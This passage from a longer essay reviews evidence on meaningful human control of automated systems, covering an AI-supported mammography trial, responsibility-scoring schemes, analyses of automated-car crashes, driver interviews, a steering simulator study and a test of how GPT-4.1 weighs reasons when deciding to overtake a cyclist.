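A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested a way of dividing the reading of mammograms between AI and radiologists. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the new arrangement, an AI first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. The researchers assigned women at random, so any large difference in results should be due to the arrangement.

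Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 12% fewer, which could be chance | – |

The new arrangement would therefore detect cancer at screening in about 67 more of every 1,000 women who have it, and it did not produce more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer. With two readings per woman, that saves nearly 900 of the 2,000 readings needed for every 1,000 women screened.

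Like the reviewer with 50 flagged cases, the radiologists spent more of their time where an error was more likely or would do more harm, but unlike her, they still read every scan. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary screening, so it cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks. It shows that screening with AI improved on screening by two radiologists. Because it had no group in which the AI worked alone, it does not show how much the radiologists improved on the AI.

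For a hospital choosing between these two arrangements, this trial is much stronger evidence than an experiment with volunteers or a well-argued framework. But the trial measured outcomes, while the tracking condition concerns how a system would behave if the relevant reasons were different. If the AI's marks were good, a radiologist who weighed them against everything else on the scan could detect the same number of cancers as one who simply accepted them. Their results would differ if the marks were wrong, or if the screening programme decided that false alarms did more harm than it had thought and asked its radiologists to call fewer women back.

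## Testing whether systems built this way are under human control

The Swedish trial measured how many cancers radiologists detected, which matters more to patients than any measure of control, but it did not test for tracking or tracing. Researchers have tried to measure tracking and tracing by scoring automated systems, analysing crashes, interviewing drivers and running experiments. Most of this research is about cars and comes from Delft University of Technology, where the four properties also originated, so researchers are often testing their own theory.

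### Scoring who understands and who answers

Tracing seems the easier condition to score, because it concerns particular people. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) identifies those people by breaking the car and its driver down into components and following the chain of control through them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes the evaluation cascade, a scheme by Calvert and others that rates the people in the chain on a six-point scale. For each of four aspects, the analyst keeps the highest score that anyone received. The analyst then goes through the aspects in order, capping each score at the one before it.

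The Delft group applied the scheme to a car that can drive either manually or by itself:

| Aspect | Score so far (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something is operating the car | 5 |
| A human is involved | 4 |
| That person understands the system and can use it | 2 |
| That person understands their moral responsibility for it | 2 |

The final score is the last of the four, 2 out of 5. Because scores can only fall, the last is always the lowest, but the table also shows where the problem starts. Here it was easy to say who or what was driving, but nobody understood well what the system might do.

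But the rule for combining scores has a flaw. An engineer might understand a car perfectly but feel no responsibility for it, while its driver accepts full responsibility with no idea how it works.

| | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the first two aspects also score 5, this car gets full marks under the cascade. But tracing requires one person who has both kinds of understanding, and nobody involved with this car has both. It has the same responsibility gap as the imagined weapon. An analyst could fix the rule by taking the lower of each person's two scores and then the highest of those, which gives this car a 0.

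The scores are also subjective. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present the table as a compressed version that policy makers and engineers can refine. It would help to have several people score the same car independently, because a score of 2 means little if another analyst would have given it a 4.

### Judging control after a crash

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues applied both conditions to three crashes: the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, and a May 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. They concluded that all three cars failed the tracking condition, because none braked suitably before hitting something that any driver would want to avoid.

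For tracing, they considered drivers and designers separately. The drivers could be expected to know that they might be blamed, but not to monitor the car well enough to prevent a crash. The designers knew the car's limits, but their companies' disclaimers suggested that they did not see themselves as responsible. Neither group met the whole condition, a kind of gap that the cascade's rule can miss.

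The choice of cases largely determines the verdict on tracking, since any car that hits something without braking would fail that test. The verdict on the designers is uncertain because a disclaimer may reflect a lawyer's advice more than an engineer's beliefs. The official report on the third crash was still pending, so the analysis relied on police statements in the press.

Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that a crash does not necessarily mean a loss of control, and that human drivers might not have avoided these crashes either. They still extend their conclusion to partially automated cars in general. Researchers would also have to examine ordinary journeys to find out how often such cars are out of control.

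### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Drivers' accounts can provide evidence from ordinary journeys. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with people testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Of 103 interviews, 99 were usable. They used text-search software to find places in the transcripts where a driving task, such as braking, was followed closely by a word such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they counted as tracking the driver's reasons.

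The table adds up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. The numbers are counts of mentions, so one driver may account for several.

| What the driver felt | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. When it did something else, they still felt safe in 13 of 50 mentions of safety. One driver kept a foot over the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another felt safe when the car was slow to brake for a stop sign, because the driver could brake instead. These drivers felt safe because they could intervene, so their answers are weak evidence of how well the car followed their reasons.

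A third driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. But the car may have departed from the driver's immediate intention (a proximal reason) and still served the plan to arrive sooner (a distal reason), which a researcher who counts only manoeuvres will miss.

The overall pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took both judgements from the same passage. A driver's complaint that the car brakes too hard counts as evidence of both poor tracking and feeling unsafe, so the two are bound to go together. The drivers also came to the study through social media and had volunteered to test unfinished software, so they may have been unusually tolerant of its mistakes. The interviews also cannot show whether the guidelines help, because Suryana and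 colleagues knew of no automated driving system designed with meaningful human control in mind.

### Shared and traded steering in a simulator

In an experiment, researchers can record what drivers do as well as what they say. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back against their hands. The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36.

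The participants drove along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. They had to pass slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles. After some practice and one trial of manual driving, each person did four trials with shared steering and four with traded steering, in random order. Each trial lasted about 100 seconds.

With traded steering, the automation stopped steering completely as soon as the driver's force exceeded a low threshold. It started to take over again once the force had stayed below that threshold for a second. With shared steering, the automation kept steering alongside the driver.

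In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed him. The car would hit him unless the driver acted. Participants knew beforehand that the automation could make such mistakes and that they had to intervene, but the motorcyclist's position varied between trials.

The researchers made eight predictions about how the drivers' behaviour would differ between the two kinds of steering, and four of them held.

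| Measure | Prediction for shared steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Held |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Held |
| Driver's greatest force on the wheel | Lower | Held |
| Number of takeovers | More | Held |
| Conflict (driver and automation pushing in opposite directions) | Less | No significant difference |
| Reversals of the steering wheel | Fewer | No significant difference |
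| Jerkiness of the car's path | Less | No significant difference |
| Distance from the automation's planned path | Greater | No significant difference |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the motorcyclist if neither changed course. This result is the most relevant to safety, because the automation was heading for a crash and only the driver could prevent it. It is also the least certain of the four, because the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03), and testing eight predictions gives a fair chance of one such result by luck. The difference in reaction time was much larger (1.33 standard deviations).

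Some of the differences in reaction time and takeovers could come from how the researchers measured them. They counted a takeover with shared steering whenever the driver began to push against the automation, but with traded steering only when the driver pushed hard enough to switch it off. They also used different signals to detect when the driver had reacted.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to traded steering, which in a real car would normally come with sounds or requests to take over. George and colleagues left these out on purpose to make the two designs feel different. The short trials also could not show whether shared steering keeps people attentive on a long journey, since drivers who expect a failure every 100 seconds have a good reason to keep watching the road.

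### What the drivers felt

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, for example about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. Five statements were based on the four properties, and the other two concerned safety and trust. None covered the first property, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same for both kinds of steering. The statement about responsibility covered only drivers' awareness of their responsibility, so the study did not test whether anyone could trace a crash to the right person.

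George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. The data supported only one of them, that drivers felt less understood the more they and the automation pushed against each other. The only other statistically significant link was the opposite of what they had predicted. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control.

With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce, on average, about three significant results for every four studies. The link between conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001) remains significant after a strict correction for this, but the link between slow reactions and feeling in control (p = 0.014) does not. The second result is too uncertain to rely on heavily until someone replicates it.

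If the link between feeling in control and reacting late is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Drivers who feel in control may become complacent and react late. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared steering brought both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their analysis had already adjusted for the kind of steering, so complacency could still explain differences between trials with the same kind of steering. Alternatively, drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which may make them feel more in control.

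Drivers also rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers had made no predictions about these ratings and treat the differences as leads for later studies. Drivers wrote that they liked being able to correct the car easily and disliked having to readjust after an abrupt takeover.

Ratings of responsibility were fairly high with both kinds of steering. George and colleagues take this to mean that telling drivers they are responsible was enough to make them feel responsible. This is plausible, but they told every driver, so the study had no comparison group. Some drivers also described feeling less responsible at times, one when shared steering forced a move and another when traded steering left nothing to do.

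George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for a way of measuring control, not findings that apply to drivers in general. The study had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed real links among the 13 for which it found no significant evidence.

### Whether felt control can stand in for control

The simulated car could not understand its driver, because its software followed a prerecorded path whatever the driver wanted and its settings did not adapt to the driver. Drivers could still feel understood when the path happened to suit them and the wheel did not resist. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the steering, even if the car has no intelligence.

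This is useful for making a car pleasant to drive, but it is a serious problem for measuring tracking with a questionnaire. A manufacturer could soften the steering and get better ratings for understanding, yet leave the car just as likely to steer into a motorcyclist. When the driver steered away, the driver and car together tracked the danger, but the driver did all the tracking.

How much control drivers felt they had did not reflect their actual control well either. The study found no significant link between ratings of control and the shortest time to collision (p = 0.62), even though a longer time suggests, if anything, better control of the car.

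A questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out whether a driver is aware of her responsibility, because awareness is a state of mind. To find out whether she can steer around a motorcyclist, researchers have to watch her try. Her feelings can also matter, because a driver who feels that the car is working against her may switch off a system that would have helped her.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman made a similar argument in a 2024 study of teams of people and firefighting robots. As George and colleagues describe it, they combined people's own reports with measures of how people and robots interacted in a firefighting computer game. They argued that reports are valuable, but that only objective measures can verify whether a system supports human control and whether people can fairly be held responsible for what the robots do.

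Their approach focused on tracing and left out tracking. In a game with distinct decisions, a researcher can check what the person knew when the robot acted, which is harder when someone is steering a car continuously. But a person can meet the tracing condition, by knowing exactly what a robot is doing and being ready to answer for it, even if the robot would do the same thing whatever she wanted.

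### What a test of tracking has to vary

To test tracking, researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the system's behaviour changes with them. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues did this in *CARE-Drive* (2026) with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which can interpret images as well as text. They showed each model a simulated view from a car stuck behind a cyclist and asked whether to overtake. Double solid lines made overtaking illegal, but most of the automated-vehicle experts in an earlier study had recommended it when the road was clear.

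Without further guidance, the models stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason to the instructions, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, along with principles for weighing them that always put avoiding physical harm first. With these reasons and an instruction to think step by step, the largest model overtook the cyclist in all 30 runs, and the smallest did so in 8.

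The stated reasons therefore changed the models' behaviour, but this does not show that the models became better at responding to reasons. Staying behind the cyclist also responds to a reason, the one legislators had for painting the lines. The test measured agreement with experts on automated vehicles, and a designer who ranked the law above efficiency would have preferred the original behaviour.

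Suryana and colleagues also gave the model either all 13 reasons or none. They did not test it with an equally long but irrelevant text, or with reasons for staying behind. If it had also overtaken in those cases, its behaviour would not have been tracking the content of the reasons.

In the next stage, they kept the reasons fixed and changed the facts. They used the largest model and the reasoning style that had agreed best with the experts, and added an oncoming car. The table gives their estimates of how often the model would overtake. In the starting case, the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody was behind, the passenger was not in a hurry and the model's explanation had no length limit. Each row changes one thing from the starting case.

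| Change | Chance of overtaking (12.4% at the start) | Is this what tracking requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% | Yes, there is more room |
| Another car is waiting behind | 34.9% | Perhaps, if holding up traffic matters enough |
| Passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% | No, this is a reason to overtake |
| Car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% (no significant change) | Probably not, as the delay and the cyclist's discomfort have grown |
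| Model may write only a few sentences | 0.2% | No, this should make no difference |

The first row is encouraging because the size of the gap is the most important fact in the scene. The last row is the most worrying because the length of an explanation has nothing to do with the road, yet limiting it almost stopped the model from overtaking. This is the same kind of fault as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. Engineers who tested the model with only one length of explanation would have missed it.

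The model's response to a car behind it was also inconsistent. A car behind made overtaking more likely when there was an oncoming car, but reduced it from 23 runs in 30 to 12 when there was none. It is hard to think of a human reason that would justify both effects. Newer models may be more consistent, and Suryana and colleagues left them out only because of cost and access.

*CARE-Drive* is closer to a test of tracking than the interviews or the simulator study, but it has no driver in it. A fuller test would have to vary four things separately:

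- **The facts.** A motorcyclist is there in one trial and absent in the next.
- **The person's reasons.** The road stays the same, but the driver wants to get to a hospital quickly in one trial and to avoid making a passenger carsick in another.
- **Something irrelevant.** The colour of the motorcycle changes, and the car should behave as before.
- **Whose reasons they are.** The driver wants to speed up while the law requires the car to slow down, and the researchers decide beforehand whose reason should prevail.

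Researchers could run such a test in the Delft simulator by recording both the path the automation would take by itself and the path the car takes with a driver. If only the second path changed with the driver's reasons, the driver would be doing all the tracking and would have to keep doing it for as long as she drove.

The second item on the list is the hardest, because researchers cannot observe a person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and colleagues mention early results in which drivers' intentions did not always match what they did. A car that learned from their driving would then follow different reasons from one that relied on their stated intentions. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning reasons, for instance by paying drivers to arrive early, but assigned reasons may be simpler than those people have when driving their own cars.

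Some reasons may also be too vague to test. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a simulation in which an automated car learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The designers left out society's changing view of acceptable risk because they had no realistic way to put it into an equation.

A test can also cover only the reasons somebody thought to include. Suryana's 2026 Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes a proposition for debate that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". That seems right for tracking, since a car that responds well to 50 reasons may still ignore the next one. Instead of claiming full control, a manufacturer could publish which reasons it tested, how often the car responded to each, and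 which irrelevant changes affected its behaviour.
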